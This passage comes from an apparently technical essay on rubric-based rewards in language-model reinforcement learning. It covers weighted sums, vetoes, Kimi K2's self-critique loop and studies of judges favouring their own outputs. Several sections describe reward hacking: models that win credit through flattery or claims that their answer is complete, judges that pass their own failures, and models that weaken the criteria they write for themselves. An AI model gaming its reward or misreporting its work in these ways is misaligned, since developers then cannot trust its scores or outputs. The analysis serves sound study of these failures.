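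Because advantages are relative, one wrong verdict can reverse an update. If the judge mistakenly accepted B as correct, the group's mean would rise to 0.786 and B's advantage would go from −0.107 to +0.214. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) show how easily a judge makes this kind of mistake. They took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the shortened answers credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

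Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ. For each token (a word or part of a word), Yazdani and colleagues compute r − log r − 1, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The result is 0 if the two probabilities match, 0.19 if training has doubled the token's probability, and 1.40 if it has multiplied it by ten. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight.

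The penalty helps preserve fluency, knowledge and everything else that the rubric leaves out, but also the habit that the developer wants to remove. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence, without dividing by the standard deviation, and the answers differ only in whether they open with praise. At the optimum, the odds that an answer opens with praise are their starting value times e^(−g/λ), where g is the reward lost by doing so. If 60% of answers open with praise at the start and g = 1/7, that share falls to 26% with λ = 0.1 and to about 0.1% with λ = 0.02. A mild style rule combined with a strong penalty can therefore reduce the flattery without eliminating it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave out the penalty in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*.

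### Vetoes

A developer determined to get rid of opening praise might set the reward to 0 whenever it appears. In the example, A's reward falls to 0 and the group's mean to 0.464. The table shows the resulting advantages, along with those from a veto on incorrect answers.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Veto on opening praise | Veto on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, opens with praise | +0.179 | −0.464 | +0.393 |
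| B: wrong, no praise | −0.107 | +0.107 | −0.464 |
| C: correct, no praise | +0.321 | +0.536 | +0.536 |
| D: wrong and off the question, no praise | −0.393 | −0.179 | −0.464 |

With the veto on praise, training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer B and away from the correct answer A. Even D does better than A. C still does best, so the veto does little harm on easy prompts, where answers like C are common. It does the most harm on hard prompts, where correct answers are scarce and some of them begin with a compliment.

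A very heavy weight has much the same effect as a veto. If the developer raises the weight on praise and keeps the others fixed, A's advantage becomes negative at a weight of about 2.7, and B's becomes positive above 4. These thresholds apply only to this group, but a style weight close to the correctness weight is risky in general.

Yu and colleagues reserve their vetoes for serious failures. They trained a model to answer questions about images and marked every criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They argue that without this rule, good performance on the additional criteria could make up for failure on the essential ones. The reward also drops to zero if the answer gets stuck in a loop, mixes languages or exceeds a length limit.

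The last column of the table applies the same idea to the bread question. Good style can no longer make up for B's faults, and A still earns less than C because it opens with a compliment. A veto makes sense for a fault that makes an answer useless, such as endless repetition, but a compliment before a correct explanation is a much smaller fault.

### Overall grades and rankings

A developer can also let the judge weigh the criteria, as Gunjal and colleagues did with the single grade from 1 to 10 that worked best for them. They told the judge to consider all the criteria together and to give lower grades to answers that violate several, but not how to weigh one criterion against another. One judge might give A a 9 and B a 3, while another might be so strict about praise that it gives both a 5. The developer would have to test the judge on examples like A and B.

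Pairwise comparisons, which Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2, produce a ranking instead of a grade. One way to turn the ranking into rewards is to give each answer the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge ranks four answers C, A, B, D, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The gap between C and A is the same as the gap between A and B, although A only adds a compliment and B is wrong. A ranking without ties always has a winner and a loser, so training continues even when all the answers are equally good, and it may then reinforce whatever small differences sway the judge.

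### When every answer gets the same verdict

A weighted sum has the opposite problem. A criterion that every rollout in a group meets, or that none meets, adds nothing to the learning signal. Suppose the bread rubric gains a fifth criterion, "is written in English", with a weight of 3. All four answers meet it, so the rewards become 9/10, 7/10, 10/10 and 5/10, with a mean of 0.775. A's advantage is 0.125 before dividing by the standard deviation. The three extra points raise A's reward and the mean equally, so they cancel. The larger denominator shrinks every advantage by the same factor, but dividing by the standard deviation reverses this and returns A to about +0.65. If none of the answers met the new criterion, the advantages would be the same.

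Criteria that give every rollout the same verdict are very common. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while training a small Qwen model on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. Every rollout met the criterion in 35.69% of pairs and none did in 25.19%, so about three-fifths of the criteria had no effect on the update. Changing their weights can't help, because the rollouts don't differ on them. Yazdani and colleagues found unanimous verdicts on 52% to 81% of criteria across four datasets and three models.

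The signal from a style rule therefore fades as the habit becomes rare. If the policy opens with praise 60% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight rollouts contain some that open with praise and some that don't. If it does so 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain both. The rule is also ineffective against a habit that the policy shows every time, because training has no better example to reinforce.

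A veto makes this last case worse. If the policy opens with praise 95% of the time, all eight rollouts do so in about two-thirds of groups. With a weighted sum, the praise verdicts in those groups cancel out, and the policy can still learn from differences in correctness. A veto on praise sets all eight rewards to zero, so the policy learns nothing from those groups.

Whole groups of answers can also tie under a weighted sum. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), where the rubrics change during training, this happened almost always because every answer met every criterion. A high average reward can therefore mean that the rubric has become too easy for the model to learn from. Yu and colleagues deal with this partly by filtering prompts before training. They sample eight answers to each prompt and keep the prompt only if at least one answer gets no credit on an essential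 criterion.

They also stretch graded scores within each group before adding them to the sum. When the task is to copy text from an image, for instance, an answer with one error and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9, and stretching widens the gap between them. If every answer exceeds a set threshold, the stretched scores run only from 0.5 to 1, so that a decent answer doesn't get a zero just because the others are slightly better.

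### Scoring by difficulty instead of fixed points

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weights with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each exam question as evidence about a student's ability, and takes into account how hard the question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. In their version, a rollout is the student and a criterion is the question. The probability that a rollout meets a criterion is

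P = Φ(a × (z − b)),

where z is the quality of the rollout, b is the difficulty of the criterion, a is its discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. When z equals b, the probability is one half. The larger a is, the more sharply the probability rises around that point. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and the researchers keep updating it with fresh verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a rollout, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

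Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2, both with a = 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. A rollout that meets only the hard criterion gets a reward of about 0.62, and one that meets only the easy criterion gets about 0.43, whereas a sum with equal weights would give them the same reward. Meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality than meeting an easy one, and failing a hard criterion is weaker evidence against it. Because the reward is no longer a sum, a unanimous verdict can also change the differences between the rollouts' rewards and so affect the update.

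Unlike a fixed weight, this would make a style rule's effect depend on how often the policy already follows it. When the policy flatters nearly all the time, an answer that meets "no opening praise" gets a large boost. Later, when the policy rarely opens with praise, an answer that does so is penalized heavily. The developer's decision that correctness is worth three times as much as the absence of praise no longer enters the reward.

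The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That is plausible when the criteria are facts that a diagnosis should mention, but doubtful when they cover both accuracy and tone, since an answer can be accurate and fawning at once. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs could use several quality scores.

The results are promising but uneven. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with training on the weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points with Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 points with Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two smaller differences mean little.

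The stronger argument for the method may be that it needs fewer verdicts from the judge. The difficulty estimates can identify the most informative criteria for each group, and a model trained on verdicts for half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of all the verdicts. The models trained this way also gave shorter answers on every dataset, by 11% to 48% on average depending on the policy. The reward didn't target length, so the choice of formula can itself affect style.

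### Evidence that rubric rewards work

Gunjal and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons of judging with and without a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts, and separately on about 20,000 scientific ones. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt using a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 rollouts per prompt. In the main baseline, the same judge graded each rollout from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Giving the judge the rubric during training improved on this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

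A second experiment separates the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by experts | 34.8% |
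| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric clearly helps a judge that has no other guidance. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric significantly surpassed the reference answer alone, but the difference is 0.3 points. The rubrics that did clearly better drew on expert knowledge in some form.

GPT-4o-mini also scored the main HealthBench test, so the 31% may be inflated. Fan and Yoon's results make this plausible. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. The training reward rose in both cases, but scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence, because a judge's preferences have little influence on the score of a multiple-choice answer. Fan and Yoon also changed the reward so that a criterion earned credit only if the answer contained and supported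 the required content. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, was then 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than with the original judging. All of these tests mainly measure content.

The 2026 study by Yu and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a demanding baseline, training that rewards only a checkable final answer. They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on each of three collections of image questions and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, counting and reading documents. Rubric rewards raised the average from 76.4 to 77.7 with one collection, from 76.4 to 78.1 with another, and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. The researchers picked the best saved version of each model by its scores on those same benchmarks, which inflates the results for both methods. The gains are small but consistent, and they suggest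 that rubrics can improve training even where a program can check the final answer.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies to report style separately. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, a large Qwen model used answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100. The same model then scored two answers from a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on every item, with help from code for items that code could check. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. Instead of GRPO, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy to favour the better answer of each pair.

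Checklists were the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements an answer meets, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. The share of FollowBench prompts on which the policy met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Two reward models, two ways of using the same judge without a checklist, and imitation of the larger model each made the policy worse on at least one benchmark.

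The study's title overstates its results, however. Skywork, one of the two reward models, beat checklists on both benchmarks of general helpfulness, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval (44.8 against 36.2) and narrowly on Arena-Hard (55.1 against 54.6). Checklists have their clearest advantage when the user gives specific requirements.

FollowBench also reports results by type of requirement. On style requirements, checklists raised the success rate from 87.3% to 90.7%, while the two reward models reached 88.0% and 89.3%. On content requirements, checklists raised it from 60.0% to 66.4%, while both reward models lowered it. The gain on style is modest, partly because the policy was already good at it. The users also asked for these styles, whereas a developer's standing rule against flattery or padding applies to users who never mentioned either. None of these studies tests whether a rubric can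 enforce such a rule without making the answers worse.

Viswanathan and colleagues added a general style rule to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100, because in early runs the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They took this as a sign of reward hacking. The rule requires the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary or off-topic material, and to match the tone that the context calls for.

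## When the model grades itself: Kimi K2 and the evidence on closed loops

Viswanathan and colleagues used a large model to score a smaller model's answers. Moonshot AI instead had Kimi K2 rank its own open-ended answers, without a stronger judge. This is a *closed loop*, meaning that the policy, or a copy of it, produces the judgments used to train it.

K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot released the model's weights and described its training in a technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Part of the reinforcement learning used tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code that must pass tests. A program can't check creative writing or answers to open-ended questions in the same way, so Moonshot introduced what it calls a self-critique rubric reward for them.

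According to the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, most earlier attempts to have language models judge quality ended in reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better at the task. DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its reason for keeping such judges out of the later training of its R1 model.

### How K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot began teaching K2 to judge answers before reinforcement learning, using public and in-house preference datasets during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitating examples. K2's initial standard for a good answer therefore came from recorded choices between answers, including any preference for length or agreement in those choices.

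In reinforcement learning, K2 is both the "actor" and the "critic". The actor writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing two at a time against a set of rubrics.

Moonshot doesn't give the formula that turns this ranking into a reward, but it does give the training objective. For each prompt, training minimises the average over the sampled answers of

(r − r̄ − τ × log(π / π_old))²,

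where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average, π is the answer's probability under the model being updated, and π_old is its probability under the previous version. The constant τ limits the size of the change. The expression is zero when π/π_old equals e^((r − r̄)/τ), so answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less.

Suppose the reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins, and τ is 0.5. In a group of four, the top-ranked answer's reward is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the objective pushes that answer towards being 2.7 times as probable as before and pushes the bottom-ranked answer down by the same factor. Because the reward depends only on the answers' order, these targets are the same even if the four answers are almost identical.

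The objective also compares each version of K2 with the previous one rather than with a fixed reference model, so it limits how far K2 moves in each step but not how far it can drift over many steps. Moonshot adds one fixed anchor, an extra training loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples. This matters in a closed loop because the examples stay the same even if K2's preferences change.

Finally, Moonshot continues to train the critic on K2's new answers to prompts with checkable results. This is meant to help the critic's standards develop along with the policy. The report doesn't make clear whether the actor and critic share weights. If they do, any update that changes how K2 writes can also change how it judges.

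### The rubrics

The critic works with three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics represent what Moonshot calls the fundamental values of its assistant:

- *Clarity and Relevance*: the answer is succinct but fully addresses the request, and avoids unnecessary detail and long lists. If the user wants a choice, the answer names one.
- *Conversational Fluency and Engagement*: the answer contributes to a natural dialogue, with relevant observations, a tone that suits the context, and follow-up questions only where they help.
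- *Objective and Grounded Interaction*: the answer keeps to the substance. It doesn't comment on the question or the conversation, and it doesn't flatter the user or their input without good reason.

The second set, the prescriptive rubrics, has two items. *Initial Praise* forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. *Explicit Justification* forbids any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it met the request. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for specific kinds of instruction, and the report doesn't reproduce it.

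Moonshot says the prescriptive rubrics are meant to eliminate reward hacking. Presumably compliments and self-justification had been winning comparisons without improving the answers, although Moonshot gives no examples or counts. A judge could take "This covers everything you asked for" as evidence that the answer is complete. K2's training on complex instructions had a similar safeguard, an additional check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

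The prescriptive rule on flattery applies only to the opening of an answer. The core rubric's rule applies to the whole answer, but only to "unwarranted" flattery or "excessive" praise, which leaves room for disagreement. A compliment in the last line therefore might break the core rubric but not the prescriptive rule.

The core rubrics can also conflict. In Lambert's example of the user panicking about a presentation, *Clarity and Relevance* favours going straight to the advice, while *Conversational Fluency and Engagement* favours acknowledging the stress first. Moonshot lists no weights for settling such conflicts, so K2 decides which rubric takes priority.

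Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", meaning the preferences it already has from earlier training. The wording doesn't make clear whether K2 may overrule even a mandatory rubric, and Moonshot doesn't say which rubrics are mandatory.

There is a reasonable case for this freedom, because neither prescriptive rule has written exceptions. A judge that applied *Explicit Justification* literally would penalise an answer for explaining why the previous one was good, even if the user had asked for that explanation. But K2's priors come partly from preference data, which is one of the most likely sources of the flattery that the rules are meant to remove. The freedom that lets the judge make sensible exceptions also lets it reward flattery, and its rankings don't show which happened.

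### A ban on hedging that the published rules don't contain

After the rubrics, *Kimi K2* briefly discusses their limitations. It describes the prescriptive rules as prohibiting self-assessments, explicit disclaimers and hedging language, with "this may not be accurate" and "I might be wrong" as examples. But the two printed rules prohibit neither disclaimers nor hedges. *Explicit Justification* covers claims that the answer is good, and "I might be wrong" is close to the opposite of such a claim.

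The printed list may be incomplete, or the critic may have extended a listed rule to cover hedges. A hedge is a comment on the answer that contains it, so a judge could treat it as self-justification or as the commentary that the third core rubric discourages. The first explanation seems more likely, because the passage describes a prohibition with sample phrases, much as the rule on praise does, rather than a habit of the judge.

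A smaller mismatch concerns decisiveness. The core rubric calls for a single answer "when a choice is expected", but the passage on limitations describes rewarding direct, decisive answers whenever users ask for a recommendation or an explanation, which covers a much larger share of conversations.

Moonshot concedes that these constraints may make K2 overstate its certainty. Outsiders can't read the exact wording of the ban Moonshot is referring to, or find out whether it had exceptions. A developer who copies the two published rules will also train on a different reward from K2's.

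### What Moonshot measured

K2's most striking result in open-ended writing comes from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. These are the win rates that *Kimi K2* gives:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% | 39.9% |
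| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

Moonshot calls both of K2's results state of the art in its appendix, though Claude Opus 4 is ahead on hard prompts. K2 has a large lead in creative writing, one of the tasks for which Moonshot introduced the self-critique reward. One would expect that lead if the reward worked, but also if training against one model's taste had produced prose that appeals to another model.

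Human votes are better evidence on that point. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, with over 3,000 blind votes. People liked its answers, but they were judging each answer as a whole, including its accuracy and usefulness. The high rank also isn't evidence against flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters lean towards the more agreeable answer.

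Moonshot also ran a private test on Chinese users' queries. K2 beat ChatGPT-4o in 65.4% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4 in 64.6% and DeepSeek-V3 in 59.6%, and lost about 17% of its comparisons with each model. The report doesn't say who or what judged these comparisons.

None of the results isolates the effect of the rubrics. To do that, Moonshot would have had to train a second version of the model without them, or with a critic that ranked answers only on overall quality, and compare the two. It ran such comparisons for other parts of the project. For example, an early version of K2 scored 23.76% on a factual quiz after training on encyclopedia text repeated ten times, and 28.94% after training on the same text rephrased in ten ways. The self-critique reward has no equivalent test, although Moonshot credits the whole arrangement with better creative writing and better understanding of what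 users want.

Several other features of the training could account for better style. Moonshot limited answer length for each type of task and penalized answers that exceeded the limit, which it says made them more concise. The hand-selected examples and the preference data from the earlier stage could also have had an effect. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* links K2's good writing to the rubrics, which is plausible but still a guess.

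Moonshot also doesn't publish counts of opening compliments or self-justifying sentences before and after training, so readers can't tell whether even the two prescriptive rules worked. Anyone can measure how often the final model flatters, because it is public. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning caused the result, because that requires the version of K2 from just before that stage, and Moonshot describes releasing only the base model and the finished one.

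### Can mathematics teach a judge about tone?

Moonshot responds to the worry about self-grading by arguing that checkable tasks keep the critic accurate. It says that what the critic learns from objective results carries over to its subjective judgments.

Suppose K2 attempts a mathematics problem eight times and a program finds five of the answers correct. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 15 comparisons with a known winner. If the critic picks the wrong answer in any of these, an update can correct the critic. Moonshot doesn't specify the form of the update, but any version has to use information of this kind.

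Such comparisons can remove some of the critic's stylistic biases. Suppose the critic favours solutions that end with "I have double-checked this result". If those solutions are wrong as often as the others, then in pairs where only one solution has the remark, favouring it will pick the wrong answer half the time. With enough examples, the critic should learn to ignore the remark. The same applies to a preference for length or impressive vocabulary.

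Mathematics results can't teach the critic that compliments are unwelcome, which is what the developer wants it to learn. The program that checks the solutions gives two correct ones the same verdict, however differently they address the reader. If compliments are unrelated to correctness, the critic learns only that a compliment doesn't indicate a correct solution. K2 probably also rarely consoles or congratulates anyone while solving equations, so the critic would see few examples.

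| Error in the critic's judgement | Can checkable tasks correct it? |
|---|---|
| Prefers a wrong solution because it is long or sounds expert | Yes |
| Accepts an answer's claim to have been checked | Yes, if such claims appear in checkable answers |
| Overlooks a broken word limit or format | Yes, code can check these |
| Accepts a claim that the supplied documents don't support | Partly; Moonshot trained a separate judge for this |
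| Prefers "Great question!" to a plain opening | No |
| Enjoys inflated praise of a weak poem | No |
| Finds a curt reply to a grieving user acceptable | No |

The carry-over from mathematics can also do harm. If K2's hesitant solutions are wrong more often than its confident ones, the critic will learn from mathematics problems to trust a confident tone, which is a poor guide on questions that nobody can settle.

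Moonshot could test its claim directly by having people choose between pairs of answers that differ only in tone, then measuring how often the critic agrees with their choices before and after its updates on mathematics and code. The report contains no such measurement.

### Judges that overlook their own failures

Research on self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of its model family, partly tests the same argument. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge their own and one another's answers, one criterion at a time. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check: IFEval, with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a test the code must pass. Because the correct verdict is known, a model has no legitimate reason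 to judge itself more generously.

Their measure uses only criteria that an answer fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A judge that misses 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, and an even-handed judge has a ratio of 1. These are the ratios for the largest open or mid-priced judge in each family, and for GPT-5:

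| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it had by far the highest ratio. A judge can have a ratio of 20 and still make few mistakes, for example by missing 0.1% of other models' failures and 2% of its own. GPT-5's few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own work, so accuracy on a checkable task evidently doesn't guarantee impartiality there, let alone in judging tone.

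The bias varies by benchmark and by judge. Pombal and colleagues report that judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass their own failed outputs. Six of the twelve judges exceeded that figure on LiveCodeBench, but none did on IFEval, where the bias was statistically significant for only two. HealthBench answers can't be checked by a program, so a majority vote of five large judges served as the reference. On that benchmark, six judges clearly favoured themselves and four were clearly harder on themselves. The bias shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, and by about 4 for GPT-5, which is still enough to change the order of closely matched models.

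A judge's ratio on code is also a poor guide to its ratio on medical conversations. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 5.97 on code and 1.00 on medical conversations, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 1.34 and 0.71. Moonshot's argument depends on good judgement carrying over from one kind of task to the other, and at least by this measure, it didn't do so reliably.

Pairwise comparison, the method K2 uses, produced much more bias than checking criteria separately. One likely reason is that a judge recognises its own output more easily when a rival's is next to it. This doesn't apply directly to K2's training, because K2 wrote every answer in the group. If it is equally lenient towards all of them, their ranking doesn't change.

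Unequal leniency does affect training. A model that misinterprets a question may write a wrong answer and then repeat the misinterpretation when it judges that answer. Such an answer loses fewer comparisons than one with a mistake K2 can detect, so training removes the detectable mistakes and leaves the others. Flattery could persist in the same way. If K2 classifies some form of it as ordinary courtesy, answers that contain it won't lose comparisons for it.

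On HealthBench, judges were more biased on negative criteria, which deduct points if the judge finds a fault, and more biased on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. This is a particular problem for style rules. A rule against opening praise, for example, is both negative and about communication. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and giving models more time to reason didn't help on IFEval.

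### Rewarding agreement with oneself

The simplest closed loops have no rubric. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers a problem many times and each attempt earns a reward if it matches the most common answer. This improves results at first, because the most common answer is usually a better guess than any single attempt. With prolonged training, however, it leads to reward hacking, because the reward measures consistency and a model can be consistently wrong.

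A model that answers "12" six times and "15" four times will become more likely to answer "12", whichever is correct. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* finds that the errors in this kind of reward are small when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The mistakes that most need correcting therefore receive the most undeserved reward, and these reward errors accumulate over training.

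K2's checkable tasks avoid this problem because a program checks the answers, as in mathematics. On open-ended tasks, the rubrics have to provide that protection. If K2 had a strong but mistaken preference, such as complimenting users on the assumption that they enjoy it, it would both follow that preference in its responses and approve of it when grading them, as it would with a confident wrong answer.

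### When the model writes the criteria too

K2 at least didn't choose its own rules. A model that writes the criteria for its own reward could pick ones that are trivial to meet, such as "the answer is in English".

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a rubric for each request and then an answer that follows it. A separate judge, trained beforehand, checked the answer against that rubric and against a reference rubric from an existing dataset. The total reward weighted the model's own rubric at 0.5, the reference rubric at 0.3 and the format at 0.2.

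The format reward is their defence against trivial criteria. For a rubric with n criteria, it is

max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5),

so ten criteria earn the full amount, eight earn 0.6, and five or fifteen earn nothing. This stops the model from writing only one or two easy criteria. It doesn't stop it from writing ten of them.

To see what each source of reward contributed, the researchers also trained versions with only one source. "Following instructions" below is the average score on three benchmarks. "Rubric quality" is how often another Qwen model correctly picks the best of several answers using rubrics the trained model wrote.

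| Training | Following instructions | Rubric quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Reference rubric only | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Model's own rubric only | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both | 57.88 | 73.63 |

The model's answers were as good with its own rubrics as with the reference ones, and the researchers see potential for self-evolution in this. But its rubrics got worse overall, falling below the original base model's score of 71.26. Rubric quality rose from 72.68 to 77.05 on mathematics, but fell from 72.42 to 65.05 on factuality and from 66.22 to 58.44 on safety.

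A developer watching only the benchmark scores would have missed this. Yu, Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the criteria had become trivial, so the cause of the decline is uncertain. The decline does show that a model can get better at meeting its own standards while those standards become a worse guide to quality. Their judge was independent of the policy, which should have made the loop safer than one where the policy also acts as judge.

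*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* reverses this division of labour and is closer to K2. People supplied the criteria from HealthBench, and the model graded its own answers against them. The abstract reports that this substantially improved the model's reasoning. That claim deserves caution, both because the ICLR conference rejected the paper for 2026 and because, in Fan and Yoon's experiments on HealthBench, scores from stronger judges fell even though a separate model had supplied the rewards. A gain under self-grading needs confirmation from a judge that had no part in the training.

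### Sixty runs with no criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) reports an experiment in which a model decided its own reward without any guidance. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, with some moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose that answer's reward, from 0 to 9. In half the runs, Zhong simply asked for a grade. In the other half, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

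Zhong ran this 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Within each half, only the random seed differed, but all 60 runs ended up at least somewhat different. Some models produced claims of human-like feelings, one group of answers included declarations of love for the universe, and other models wrote like Party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, while trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. In one run, the model learned to write that its answer was complete and deserved full marks, which is the kind of sentence that K2's rule on self-justification targets.

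Zhong calls this a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models also said yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious mean little. The divergence is harder to dismiss, and a simple calculation shows how it can happen.

Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the change in a habit's share, p, as roughly β × p(1 − p) × gap. A fixed judge's preferences don't change during training, so with weak training pressure the habit should go the same way in every run. Suppose instead that the judge favors whatever the model already does more often, so that the gap is p − 0.5, and that β is 0.5. If chance puts the habit at 52% in one run and 48% in another, the shares after 20 updates are about 70% and 30%, so a chance difference of 4 percentage points has grown to about 40.

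A written rule can prevent this for the habit it names. If the judge also takes off 0.6 for the habit, the gap becomes p − 1.1, which is negative for every share, so the habit declines in all runs. If the judge balances the rule against its own preferences and takes off only 0.3, the gap is p − 0.8. The habit then declines from a starting share of 60% but keeps growing from 90%, where the developer most needs the rule to work.

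### Which of these loops resemble K2's

| Loop | Who wrote the criteria | Who gives the verdict | What training can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Moonshot | K2 | Written rubrics, results of checkable tasks, hand-selected examples |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Nobody | A majority of the model's own answers | The questions |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues, own rubric only | The model | A separate judge | The judge, the preferred number of criteria |
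| *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* | HealthBench's human authors | The model | The criteria |
| Zhong | Nobody | The model | The prompts, the scale from 0 to 9 |

Self-grading on HealthBench is the most similar to K2's training, because people wrote the criteria and the policy applied them. But HealthBench's criteria are specific to each conversation, whereas K2's published rubrics are general and leave far more to the judge. Zhong's experiment is the least similar. K2 is hundreds of times larger than the model in that experiment, compares answers instead of grading them, and learns from checkable tasks at the same time, so we should not expect it to behave the same way.

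For the habits that Moonshot named, K2's loop includes a fixed standard from outside the model, provided that the critic enforces it. Habits that no rubric mentions, such as a fondness for a certain metaphor or sentence rhythm, are restrained only by the general wording of the core rubrics, the data team's unpublished rubrics and the hand-selected examples. Mathematics and code tasks offer little help with these habits, and K2's own preferences determine most of the comparisons.

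## How a model satisfies the rules without writing better

Suppose training against the bread rubric raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, but readers like the answers no more than before. The judge may be crediting criteria that the answers don't meet, as GPT-4o-mini did after Fan and Yoon deleted the required content. Or the answers may meet the criteria but be worse in ways that the rubric doesn't mention. A more accurate judge would help with the first problem but might do little about the second, because it would still be applying an incomplete rubric.

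In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. Their experiments at Scale AI concern medicine and science, but the results matter for style because the most obvious damage was to conciseness and relevance.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. They trained twice in each subject and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

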